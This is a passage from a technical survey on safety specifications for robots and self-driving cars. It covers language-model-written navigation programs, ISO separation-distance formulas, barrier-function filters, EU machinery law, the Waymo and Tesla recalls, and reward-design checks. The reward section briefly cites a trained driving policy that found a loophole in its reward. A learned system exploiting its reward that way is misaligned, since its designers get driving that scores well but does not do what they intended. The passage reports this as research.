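Two other benchmarks support the finding that robots often reach their goal unsafely. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six published systems that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings, and 38.5% to 56.8% of their successful runs included contact with an obstacle. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used signal temporal logic to check how robots handled objects in related simulated kitchens. Between 38.0% and 55.8% of the successful runs broke at least one rule, such as a 200-newton limit on contact force. GR00T N1.5, one of the four VLAs in OSMA-Bench, had the highest share. Some rules are strict,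 such as the one against pushing a nearby object more than 5 mm. Neither benchmark tests whether the robot takes more care around a person than around a box.

### The slow-down zone that never took effect

To find out why the index stayed low even with code, Bae and colleagues examined the programs written by one VLM, Qwen3.5-9B. They applied the same kind of index to the clearances and speeds in the programs, before any robot moved, and the programs scored 0.45. When they showed the model the same scenes and asked only for a clearance and a speed, it scored 0.98.

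The model could rank the obstacles almost perfectly, but its programs left out much of that ranking. They often set no clearance for fragile objects, which lowered the average for that tier to 12 cm, compared with 34 cm for robust objects and 47 cm for living ones.

The attempted fix was to have the model choose the values in one query and write the rest of the program in another. This raised the index of the values to 0.97, but the index of the robot's motion hardly changed, from 0.38 to 0.39. The programs specified lower speeds near living obstacles, but the robot never slowed down.

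The cause was a mismatch between two distances. The planner keeps the edge of the robot outside the clearance, but it applies the lower speed only when the robot's centre is inside the slow-down zone. Suppose the robot has a radius of 0.3 m:

```python
clearance = 0.5      # from the baby to the robot's edge
robot_radius = 0.3
slow_zone = 0.7      # from the baby to the robot's centre

closest_centre = clearance + robot_radius      # 0.8
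slows_down = slow_zone >= closest_centre       # False
```

The robot's centre never comes closer than 0.8 m, so a zone of 0.7 m has no effect. Someone who read only the two settings would probably approve them, since the zone is larger than the clearance. To spot the mistake, a reader has to know that the planner measures the clearance to the robot's edge and the zone to its centre. An automated check could compare the two distances, as described under testing and maintaining specifications.

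In OSMA-Bench, the centre of the robot stayed about 36 cm outside the clearance. Qwen3.5-9B's original programs failed to reach that distance in three ways:

| What the program did with the slow-down zone | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Put it around a different object | 65.0% |
| Put it around the right obstacle, but made it smaller than the clearance | 34.9% |
| Left it out | 0.2% |

Zones placed around the right obstacle had an average radius of 30 cm, compared with an average clearance of 40.5 cm. The model had copied the 30 cm from an example in its prompt.

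The prompt also limited both the clearance and the radius of the slow-down zone to 80 cm. Because the robot's centre was 36 cm beyond the clearance, a zone within that limit could work only if the clearance was 44 cm or less. The programs specified an average clearance of 47 cm for living obstacles, which would have required a zone radius of at least 83 cm. So for a typical living obstacle, the model could not have written a working zone without also reducing the clearance. The engineers and the language model both contributed to this specification error.

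### The three-step repair

Bae and colleagues then split the work into three steps:

1. The model chooses the clearance.
2. It receives that clearance and chooses the speed and the radius of the slow-down zone, which can now be up to 200 cm.
3. It writes the program as before, and ordinary code replaces the values for the obstacle with those from the first two steps.

Before the program runs, a line of hand-written code enlarges any zone still too small to reach the robot's path. The model chose a large enough zone in 59.0% of tasks, and this line enlarged the zone in the other 41.0%.

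| Version | Index of the values | Index of the motion | Reached the goal | Reached it without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0.45 | 0.38 | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Original with safety advice in the prompt | 0.57 | 0.51 | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Values and program in two steps | 0.97 | 0.39 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Three steps | 0.93 | 0.58 | 96.5% | 95.7% |

The three-step version has the highest index, and the robot's average speed ratio near living obstacles fell from 1.04 to 0.49. The experiment doesn't show how much of this improvement required a third step, because the two-step version already had well-ordered values and was not tested with the same correction to the zones. The safety advice, only a few sentences about vulnerable people and the consequences of a collision, produced more than half of the improvement, although its slow-down zones never took effect either. Its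 programs requested larger clearances near living obstacles. Each version ran only once per task, so small differences between them may not be reliable.

The repair also made some tasks fail. All 22 failures of the three-step version involved living obstacles for which the model had specified at most 20% of normal speed, usually over a wide zone. In 17 of these runs, the robot ran out of time without touching anything, and in the other five it touched the obstacle while passing slowly. Doubling the steps allowed for each part of the path made only six of the 22 succeed. Bae and colleagues suggest a minimum speed, which would be another written rule.

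The index doesn't reflect these failures, because it includes only tasks that every version completed without a collision. If a robot stalls beside a baby, that task is excluded, while the robot's slow passes in other tasks improve its score.

A robot can slow down near a person and still reach its goal. In *GenerativeMPC* (2026), when a VLM recognises a person, the system lowers the robot's top speed from 0.25 to 0.10 m/s. The trip took about 45% longer, but the robot reached its goal and kept at least the chosen minimum distance from a stationary person. Because the system changes the speed limit directly, it avoids the mismatch between a slow-down zone and a clearance.

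The results with OSMA-Bench also depended on the kitchens' colours and materials, which should not matter. When Bae and colleagues changed only these, 24 tasks that the three-step version had completed without a collision failed, and 9 that had failed succeeded. All 24 involved living obstacles, and in those tasks the average radius of the slow-down zone grew from 106 to 130 cm, although the kitchen's geometry was identical. Anyone can read the values in such a program, but the values for one kitchen don't show what the model will write for another.

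With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, the three-step version no longer had the best index score, at 0.44 compared with 0.59 for one form of safety advice. But that advice reduced the share of runs that reached the goal from 96.8% to 73.1%, while the three-step version reached it in 89.4% of runs. All the models in the study were open and had at most 35 billion parameters, so larger models might write better programs from the start.

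### Why the clearances stayed in the wrong order

The repair corrected the robot's speed but not its distance. The three-step version requested sensible clearances, which were in the right order in 34 of the 35 settings, but the distances the robot kept were in the right order in only one.

| Three-step version, averages | Living | Fragile | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested clearance | 51 cm | 36 cm | 29 cm |
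| Smallest distance kept | 41 cm | 54 cm | 31 cm |

Much of this is due to furniture, because four of the six fragile obstacles stand on tables and the planner has to keep the robot clear of the whole table. The robot therefore stays about 60 cm from a glass of wine whatever clearance the program specifies. Without those four obstacles, the average distance for the fragile tier falls to 40 cm, and the order is right in 62% of settings. This weakens the index as a measure of caution, since an object's placement can lower a robot's score.

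The planner's cost function also leads the robot to pass as close as the clearance allows. The planner minimizes path length outside the clearance, so leaving extra room doesn't lower the cost. If the clearance is 50 cm and the kitchen has space to pass at 90 cm, the planner still takes the shorter path at 50 cm. Bae and colleagues propose a cost that falls gradually with distance instead of stopping at the edge of the clearance.

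*G2-Nav* (2026) uses a cost of this kind:

$$C=\lambda_1C_{\text{goal}}+\lambda_2C_{\text{obs}}+\lambda_3C_{\text{obj}}+C_{\text{trav}}$$

The first term is the distance to the goal, the second covers fixed obstacles, and the last penalizes places where the robot can't drive. $C_{\text{obj}}$ adds an oval area of cost around each person or object that the robot should treat with care. The cost is highest at the centre and falls smoothly with distance, so moving further away always reduces it a little. Giving a baby a higher peak cost than a vase would express the order of the tiers directly. But the cost is only a penalty, so the baby would still need a fixed minimum clearance inside the oval.

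### Prompts and filters for VLAs

The researchers had no clearance or speed setting to inspect in a VLA, so they tried to change its behaviour through instructions. They gave π0.5-OpenTau, the VLA with the most collision-free successes, increasingly specific ones. The most explicit was to slow to half speed near the obstacle and keep a wider distance. The model's index stayed close to zero, and the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision fell from 38.7% with the plain instruction to 34.7%.

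They also had a VLM choose among several possible continuations every five seconds, using simulated images of each. In the best configuration, the share of collision-free successes rose from 37.9% to 44.6%, but the index fell from −0.059 to −0.204. The VLM's options differed little, with paths typically averaging only about 10 cm apart. In a separate check on 270 decisions where some but not all continuations led to a collision, two VLMs picked a safe one 58.1% and 51.5% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a random choice. It therefore isn't clear that the VLM's judgement produced the gain.

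The VLAs may nevertheless contain some of the knowledge they need. GR00T N1.5 includes a VLM that its robot training left unchanged, but the released version lacks the layers that produce text. Bae and colleagues added the missing layers from another model and asked the VLM for clearances and speeds. Its answers scored 0.573, well above any score for GR00T's driving. This evidence is limited because the borrowed layers may have supplied part of the answer, and the average clearance for fragile objects was slightly smaller than for robust ones. In another test, a simple classifier received only the signals that reach the part of GR00T that produces movement. It correctly identified which of the 18 obstacles was present 61.7% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

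*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses such signals more directly. Its method identifies the object the robot is currently working with by reading a VLA's internal signals, treats everything else as an obstacle, and passes this information to a written safety filter. The VLA needs no further training.

Pham and colleagues also added written code to learned policies without changing them. Before each forward step, their program checks whether a depth camera shows anything within 5 cm of where the robot's body would end up. It also records places where the robot has got stuck. If the way is blocked, the program turns the robot towards the nearest clear direction, moves it forward and returns control to the policy. In simulations where robots can't slide along walls, this reduced steps with a collision by 62% to 98% and raised success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. But the program applies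 the same 5 cm to every obstacle, so although it can stop a robot from hitting a baby, it doesn't make the robot more careful around a baby than around other obstacles.

A learned policy can adjust its distance from people and objects if it was trained to take that preference as an input. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), a policy trained by reinforcement learning takes a list of weights, including one for distance to people and one for distance to fragile objects. A language-based system sets the weights from what the user says. On a real robot, a high weight for distance to people produced the largest average distance from them in every environment tested. An engineer can read and change the weights, but the policy's response to them is learned.

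### Whether people want more distance

The index always treats more distance from a person as better, which tests with people suggest is too simple. *RESONATE* (2026) compared several conventional navigation programs in real encounters between robots and people. Two that kept their distance well in crowded scenes succeeded only 20% of the time in a narrow turn. Programs that used sampling-based MPC spent much of their time very close to people in tight spaces, yet people often rated them among the best. Someone waiting in a narrow kitchen may prefer a robot that passes close by and leaves quickly to one that stops a metre away and blocks the door.

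## Fixed safety limits for robots working near people

When somebody in a factory walks towards a moving robot arm, the arm has to slow down, and it has to stop before the person can touch it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016, and since 2025 it has been part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Keeping this distance is a requirement rather than a preference, so the limit applies whatever motion the planner or a learned policy selects.

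### The protective distance

The arm has to stop before its distance from a person falls below the protective distance. As *Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains, this distance runs from any dangerous moving part of the robot to any person in the shared workspace. It is a sum:

$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

- $S_h$ is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops.
- $S_r$ is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake.
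- $S_s$ is the robot's stopping distance.
- $C$ is an allowance for reach, because a hand can enter the monitored area some way before a sensor detects it.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

According to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a system that doesn't measure a person's speed has to assume 1.6 m/s. Suppose a robot moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.1 m to stop. Before it stops, a person approaching at the assumed speed would cover 0.64 m and the robot would cover 0.15 m, so the robot has to start reacting while they are still more than 0.79 m apart.

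| Part of the sum | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel during reaction | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | | 0.10 m |
| Allowances for reach and errors | | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance | | 0.99 m |

Almost two thirds of the total distance comes from the person's walking, so a slow camera or weak brakes can require more space than a fast robot.

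The formula is simple, but published examples show that it is easy to get the inputs wrong. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a distance of 0.236 m for a UR10e arm moving at 5 m/s, before allowances for the sensor. That figure assumes that the arm stops in 100 ms and travels only 50 mm while stopping. An arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 100 ms travels 250 mm, which would raise the total to about 0.44 m.

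*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives a minimum separation of about 0.8 m for a smaller arm moving at 0.5 m/s, but measures it from the robot's base. If the arm is reaching 0.4 m towards a person, its hand is only 0.4 m from them when the stop command comes. That is too close unless the allowances include the arm's reach.

### From a distance to a speed limit

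The same rule can set a speed limit instead of a stopping point. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) describes this conversion. For a robot that brakes at a steady rate $a$, solving the sum for the robot's speed gives

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{v_h^2+(aT)^2+2a(S-C)}-aT-v_h$$

where $S$ is the current distance, $v_h$ the person's speed towards the robot, $T$ the reaction time and $C$ now stands for all the allowances together. The table uses a braking rate of 2 m/s², a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and allowances of 0.2 m.

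| Distance to the person | Limit if the system assumes 1.6 m/s | Limit if it measures that she is standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.33 m/s | 2.49 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.61 m/s | 1.60 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.15 m/s | 0.91 m/s |
| 0.36 m | 0 | 0.62 m/s |

Measuring the person's speed lets the robot move much faster, but the calculation then assumes she won't start walking. If she sets off at 1.6 m/s when the arm is 1.0 m away and moving at 1.60 m/s, the arm would need to be 2.44 m away to stop in time.

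Many installations use a coarser version with three zones, which *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes. The robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when she enters the yellow zone, and stops when she enters the red zone.

ISO/TS 15066 also covers power and force limiting, which permits contact as long as it is gentle enough. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how a limit on the energy of a collision becomes a limit on speed. The usual form is

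$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\mu}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \frac{1}{\mu}=\frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}$$

Here $F_{\max}$ is the highest force permitted on a body part, $k$ is the stiffness of that part, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. With illustrative values of 150 N, 75 N per millimetre, 4 kg and 1 kg, the limit is 0.61 m/s. This limit lets the arm keep that speed at any distance from her but allows it to bump into her, whereas the limits in the table's first column slow it to 0.15 m/s at half a metre. The controller in Text2Interaction, from the handover case, offers presets for both kinds of limit.

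### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2025 edition of the standard with the 2011 edition. The 2011 edition named four ways for people and robots to work together, including speed and separation monitoring, but gave no details on how to implement them. ISO/TS 15066 supplied those details, and the 2025 edition makes much of that specification part of the standard, with the distance formulas in a binding annex. ISO (2025) still describes the specification as a complement to the standard.

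A robot's installer now has to tell its user how many people the monitoring allows for and what stopping distances it is based on. Where the robot may touch people, the installer also has to measure the force and pressure of the contact.

The new edition also requires the settings of safety software to be protected against unauthorised changes and to have a checksum, a short code calculated from the settings that changes if they do. A checksum would show that somebody had cut the assumed reaction time from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds, but not that 0.1 was already too low for the camera in use.

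Hartmann and colleagues list several kinds of robot that the standard for manufacturers excludes, including household consumer products and service robots that deal with the public. The standard would therefore not cover most of the kitchen robots in the other cases.

### How a filter overrides a command

A speed limit needs a program that enforces it. A safety filter like the one for the cup and the laptop can do this for any planner or learned policy, by sending the motors the permitted command closest to the one it receives:

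$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u\lVert u-u_{\text{cmd}}\rVert^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

- $u_{\text{cmd}}$ is the command that the filter receives, and $u_{\text{safe}}$ is the one it sends on.
- $h(x)$ is the control barrier function. It is positive when the robot's state $x$ is in the permitted region, zero at the edge and negative beyond it.
- $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command $u$.
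- $\alpha$ is a function that is zero at zero and increases with $h$. It sets how fast the robot may approach the edge.

Suppose $h$ is the distance to the edge in metres and $\alpha(h) = 2h$. A learned policy outputs a hand velocity of 0.3 m/s towards the edge and 0.2 m/s sideways.

| Distance to the edge | Permitted approach speed | Speed after the filter, towards the edge | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
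| 0.50 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.01 m | 0.02 m/s | 0.02 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 m/s |

The hand slides along the edge of the forbidden region without crossing it. The filter doesn't depend on how the policy works, which is its main appeal for learned policies that nobody can check line by line. But it only corrects the present command and doesn't plan a path around the region. If the target lies straight ahead on the far side, the hand stops at the edge and stays there.

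A robot that starts in the permitted region and always meets the condition will provably never leave that region. For a real robot, this guarantee depends on several assumptions. The sensors have to detect the person, since somebody hidden behind a cabinet has no effect on $h$. There also has to be a command that meets the condition, and there may be none if the person walks towards the arm faster than it can back away.

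Brunke and colleagues also assume that their filter directly controls the speed of each joint, so their condition has no term for stopping distance. At 45 updates a second, a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 1.1 cm between updates. That may not matter next to a laptop, but near a person an engineer would have to add a margin. The protective distance includes reaction and stopping, but it can be too short if someone moves faster than the assumed walking speed. A person running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in the 0.4 seconds of the first example, so a distance of 0.99 m isn't enough.

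### Constraints from a language model

For each spatial rule that the language model selects, Brunke and colleagues define $h=g-1$, where $g$ equals 1 on the surface of the closed shape around the forbidden space and increases outside it. For an ellipsoid, the simplest shape of this kind,

$$g=\left(\frac{x}{a_x}\right)^2+\left(\frac{y}{a_y}\right)^2+\left(\frac{z}{a_z}\right)^2$$

where $x$, $y$ and $z$ give the hand's position relative to the centre, and $a_x$, $a_y$ and $a_z$ are the distances from the centre to the surface in each direction.

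This $h$ has no units and depends on the size of the shape. Under the researchers' limit $\alpha(h)=h^2$, a hand 10 cm from the surface may approach at 0.23 m/s if the shape extends 10 cm from its centre, but at only 0.05 m/s if it extends 40 cm. The robot would therefore approach the larger object more slowly even if the language model had specified the same caution for both.

Also, $h^2$ increases with $h$ only while $h$ is positive. If somebody slid a laptop under the cup, $h$ would become negative, and the condition as printed would still let the hand move further into the forbidden space. With $2h$ instead, the filter would make the hand move out. The experiments couldn't reveal this difference because only the robot moved things in the scenes.

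The filter worked every time in those static scenes. The researchers steered the arm along 40 trajectories with each method, five for each of eight combinations of scene and held object. The table shows the share of time steps with at least one constraint violation for five combinations not described earlier.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Filter for collisions and the arm's own limits | Full filter |
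|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

Ordinary collision avoidance misses dangers that don't involve contact. For example, a candle can endanger a nearby balloon without touching it, so a filter that only prevents collisions made almost no difference in that case.

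The filter also worked with learned policies in a real kitchen, on five tasks with five trials each. It stopped them from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a separate user study, people moving a bottle by remote control completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it. The filter also cut the time spent violating safety limits from 5% to zero. So a filter doesn't always slow work down, perhaps because people can steer less cautiously when it catches their mistakes.

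### Machine learning in EU safety law

The language model in Brunke and colleagues' system helps determine what the filter forbids. EU law treats a robot that relies on machine learning to protect people differently from one that uses fixed rules. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Stopping an arm before it reaches a person fits that definition.

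| Safety function | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Logic unit with fixed rules | The manufacturer, if it follows official standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise an outside body |
| System with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" | Always an outside body |

When such a system is built into a machine, the compulsory outside assessment covers only that system. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to confine learning to the planner and put a fixed filter after it. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a neural network that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory. This matters in practice because many camera systems that detect people use such networks.

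The regulation also restricts what a robot may learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A robot could learn that its owner prefers it to work faster, but it couldn't shorten the protective distance as a result. A self-evolving control system must also stay within its defined task and movement space, keep records of its safety decisions for a year, and remain correctable at all times.

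The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed how these rules fit with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The machinery regulation's January 2027 start date and compulsory outside assessment haven't changed. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should in principle not need a second assessment under the AI Act.

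### Lost speed and missing distinctions

Fixed limits usually make a robot's work take longer when people are nearby. If the limits are set for an assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s, an arm that passes half a metre from a worker has to slow to 0.15 m/s, even if she has her back to it and has stood still for an hour.

A planner can recover some of this time if it accounts for the limit. Suppose the direct path is 1.0 m long, with 0.3 m of it half a metre from the worker and the rest a metre away. The slow stretch takes 2.0 seconds and the whole path about 3.2 seconds. A 1.5 m detour that stays a metre away takes about 2.5 seconds. A planner that minimises length would choose the direct path and leave the filter to slow the arm down. A planner whose cost function measures travel time under the same limit would choose the detour, which is faster and further from the worker.

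Better planning doesn't help with differences that the rule leaves out. The protective distance is the same for an arm holding a sponge and one holding a knife, unless an engineer changes the allowances. It is also the same for a trained worker reaching for a part and a visitor who has wandered in. A household robot would need a separate rule to give a baby more room than an adult.

A language model lets a robot make more distinctions, but only in forms that engineers have prepared. Brunke and colleagues' system can query its language model about many kinds of object but only 12 spatial relations, such as above, under and around. It also labels each object with the closest match from an existing list of categories, so an unusual device may get the wrong label and therefore the wrong rules. The researchers plan to add verbs such as "blocking", which could cover an arm that stops in front of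 a fire exit.

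## Cost settings in self-driving cars

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley at low speed. The car had no passengers, and nobody was hurt. The software had given the pole a low "damage score". Waymo's driverless taxis share software, so a wrong setting in one car is usually in all of them. Within three weeks, Waymo had changed the software and the map in all 672 affected cars and filed a recall.

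### The pole in the alley

Waymo described the error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a form that manufacturers submit to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. A car could hit a pole or a similar permanent object if four conditions held at once:

1. The object stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
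2. The perception system gave the object a low damage score.
3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car react and steer clear.

The fourth condition makes the error easy to miss in testing. If a bin had stood next to the pole, the car would probably have avoided the bin, and therefore the pole too.

| Date in 2024 | Step |
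|---|---|
| 21 May | Collision; Waymo starts updating the map |
| 22 May | A safety committee starts overseeing the analysis and two corrections |
| 29 May to 3 June | Waymo installs new software in all affected cars |
| 5 June | Its safety board decides that the old software and map require a report |
| 6 June | All affected cars now use the new map |
| 10 June | Waymo files the recall |

The recall was therefore a formal notice of a correction Waymo had already made. According to The Drive, engineers reportedly installed the software in person at the company's shop.

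### What a damage score does

Waymo didn't explain how its planner uses the score, but a planner needs some number of this kind. A car that treated every object as a wall would brake hard for plastic bags, and the car behind might run into it. A simple cost for pulling over, with invented numbers, could be

cost = metres short of the pick-up point + w × damage score of anything the car would hit

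Suppose w is 10 and the pole has a score of 0.1. Driving on has a cost of 1 and stopping 3 m short has a cost of 3, so the car hits the pole. It would stop only if the score were above 0.3. An engineer could correct this by raising w or the pole's score.

| Object | Original score | Original, w = 10 | Weight raised to 40 | Pole's score raised to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility pole | 0.1 | Hits it (1) | Stops (4) | Stops (9) |
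| Tall weeds | 0.08 | Drives through (0.8) | Stops (3.2) | Drives through (0.8) |
| Plastic bag | 0.02 | Drives over it (0.2) | Drives over it (0.8) | Drives over it (0.2) |

Both corrections keep the car from hitting the pole, but the higher weight also makes it stop for weeds. Changing only the pole's score looks better if the software can distinguish poles from weeds. If the new score applies to anything thin and upright, the car will still stop for weeds. Engineers therefore have to test a correction on objects the car already handled well, including those it should drive over. Regression tests, discussed in the section on testing and maintaining specifications, do this routinely.

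According to The Robot Report, Waymo's update corrected the low damage score. In the recall report, Waymo mentioned only an improved response to poles and similar objects, and it marked the cause of the defect as "not reported". The error was in the specification if the software recognised a pole and still gave it a low score, or in perception if the software classified the pole as something soft.

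The map update is a separate safeguard. A hard road edge probably limits where the car may drive, so it would keep the car away from that pole even if the score were wrong again. But it only helps where the map includes the edge.

### A written rule that allowed rolling stops

Tesla's recall of February 2022 involved software that did what its engineers intended. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Beta) could take a car through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver has to stop, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The company listed seven conditions in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). Written as code, with invented names, they would look like this:

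```python
may_roll_through = (
    enabled_in_profile
    and all_way_stop
    and speed_mph < 5.6
    and not relevant_moving_cars
    and not relevant_pedestrians_or_cyclists
    and sufficient_visibility
    and max(speed_limits_mph) <= 30
)
```

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. The car would have passed a test that compared its behaviour with this rule. The mistake was in the rule, because a stop sign requires a stop even when the junction is empty.

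Tesla released the function in October 2020 and, after two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, decided to disable it in all 53,822 affected cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. Even if he was right about the record so far, a company can't give itself an exception to a traffic law by listing the conditions under which it considers the exception safe.

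Because rolling through stop signs was written into the code, it was at least easy to identify and switch off. A planner trained on human driving could learn the same behavior from drivers who do it, and there would be no single line of code to disable.

Disabling the function did not end the complaints about stopping. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the Beta software. Fortune (2023) lists failure to come to a complete stop among the problems the regulator cited. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, the agency had raised concerns about four kinds of road environment. These accounts don't establish whether a written rule or learned behaviour caused the later failures.

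### Eight checks for a reward function

An engineer can find some specification errors by simple calculation before the car drives. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks for such errors and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of these in detail, usually with help from the researchers who had designed the rewards.

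| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of measuring the outcome? | Clearly yes in 13 of 19 publications |
| Does it rank trajectories as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Does it accept a reasonable amount of risk? | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
| Has a trained policy found a loophole? | One example, a racing car that always stayed in the middle of the track |
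| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count given |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count given |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 cases where they described the process |
| Does the publication describe the whole problem? | Yes in only 1 of 10 |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing any of the other four is only a warning. One reward failed the first check because it penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

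Even progress towards the destination is hard to measure well. If the reward is proportional to the share of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway gets the same average reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

### Crashing compared with staying parked

The second check compares a drive that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues applied it to a reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator:

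reward = metres of progress + 0.05 × increase in speed in km/h − 0.00002 × collision damage − 2 × share of the car on the sidewalk − 2 × share of the car in the other lane

Collision damage ranges from 0 to 1. The table assumes a 1 km route, a speed of 60 km/h and a crash that destroys the car.

| Part of the reward | Parked | Crash halfway | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
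| Speed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Collision damage | 0 | −0.00002 | 0 |
| Leaving the lane | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |

The crash earns 501 points more than staying parked. Destroying the car costs as much as losing 0.02 mm of progress.

A reward for crossing a junction also passes this check. It gives −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds, −10 for a crash and +1 for reaching the other side. If a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, it scores 0.8, and a crash halfway scores −10.1. Staying parked until the 20-second time limit scores −1, so the outcomes are correctly ranked, with crossing first, staying parked second and crashing last.

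The third check measures how much risk the reward accepts. Let p be the probability of success at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

$$0.8p-10.1(1-p)=-1\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p=\frac{9.1}{10.9}\approx 0.83$$

The reward therefore favours driving even if almost one crossing in six ends in a crash. Over crossings of about 20 m, that is one crash every 110 m.

The time limit also affects this result. The original experiment allowed 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view. If the other assumptions stay the same, staying parked now earns −3 and p falls to 0.65, so attempting the junction scores as well on average as staying parked even if 35% of attempts end in a crash. A longer limit gives the car more time, but it also raises the crash risk at which an attempt is still rewarded over waiting at junctions with poor visibility.

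The crash penalty of 10 would have to be raised to about 9 million to require at least 100,000 km per crash with the 20-second limit. Such a large penalty can make learning difficult, because staying parked may be the best-scoring option for a program that still drives badly. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also suggest expressing every outcome in money. US agencies already have some of the figures, such as the Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for a statistical life.

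These rewards came from research in simulators, including a racing game, so they are not evidence about the settings in commercial cars. The checks also require judgement. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive way to validate driving rewards, but considered it impractical to search by hand for every behaviour a reward might accidentally encourage.

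### A hand-written planner on nuPlan

Hand-written scores can also produce good driving, at least in simulation. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared hand-written and learned planners on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving.

In an open-loop test, the planner predicts where the human driver went, and its predictions don't affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the simulated car, so its errors change the situations it faces next. The other cars either repeat their recorded movements (non-reactive) or adjust their speed to the traffic ahead (reactive).

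The written planner, PDM-Closed, starts with the centre line of the lane. It creates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions, simulates four seconds of each, and scores them for traffic rules, progress and comfort. It then picks the path with the highest score, or brakes hard if even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds. Each candidate sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000:

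$$\text{acceleration}=a-a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta}-a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $s^*$ the safety margin. Engineers set the acceleration limit $a$ and the exponent $\delta$. With $a$ at 1 m/s² and $\delta$ at 4, a car at half its target speed and twice the safety margin accelerates at 0.69 m/s². If the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the car starts to slow down.

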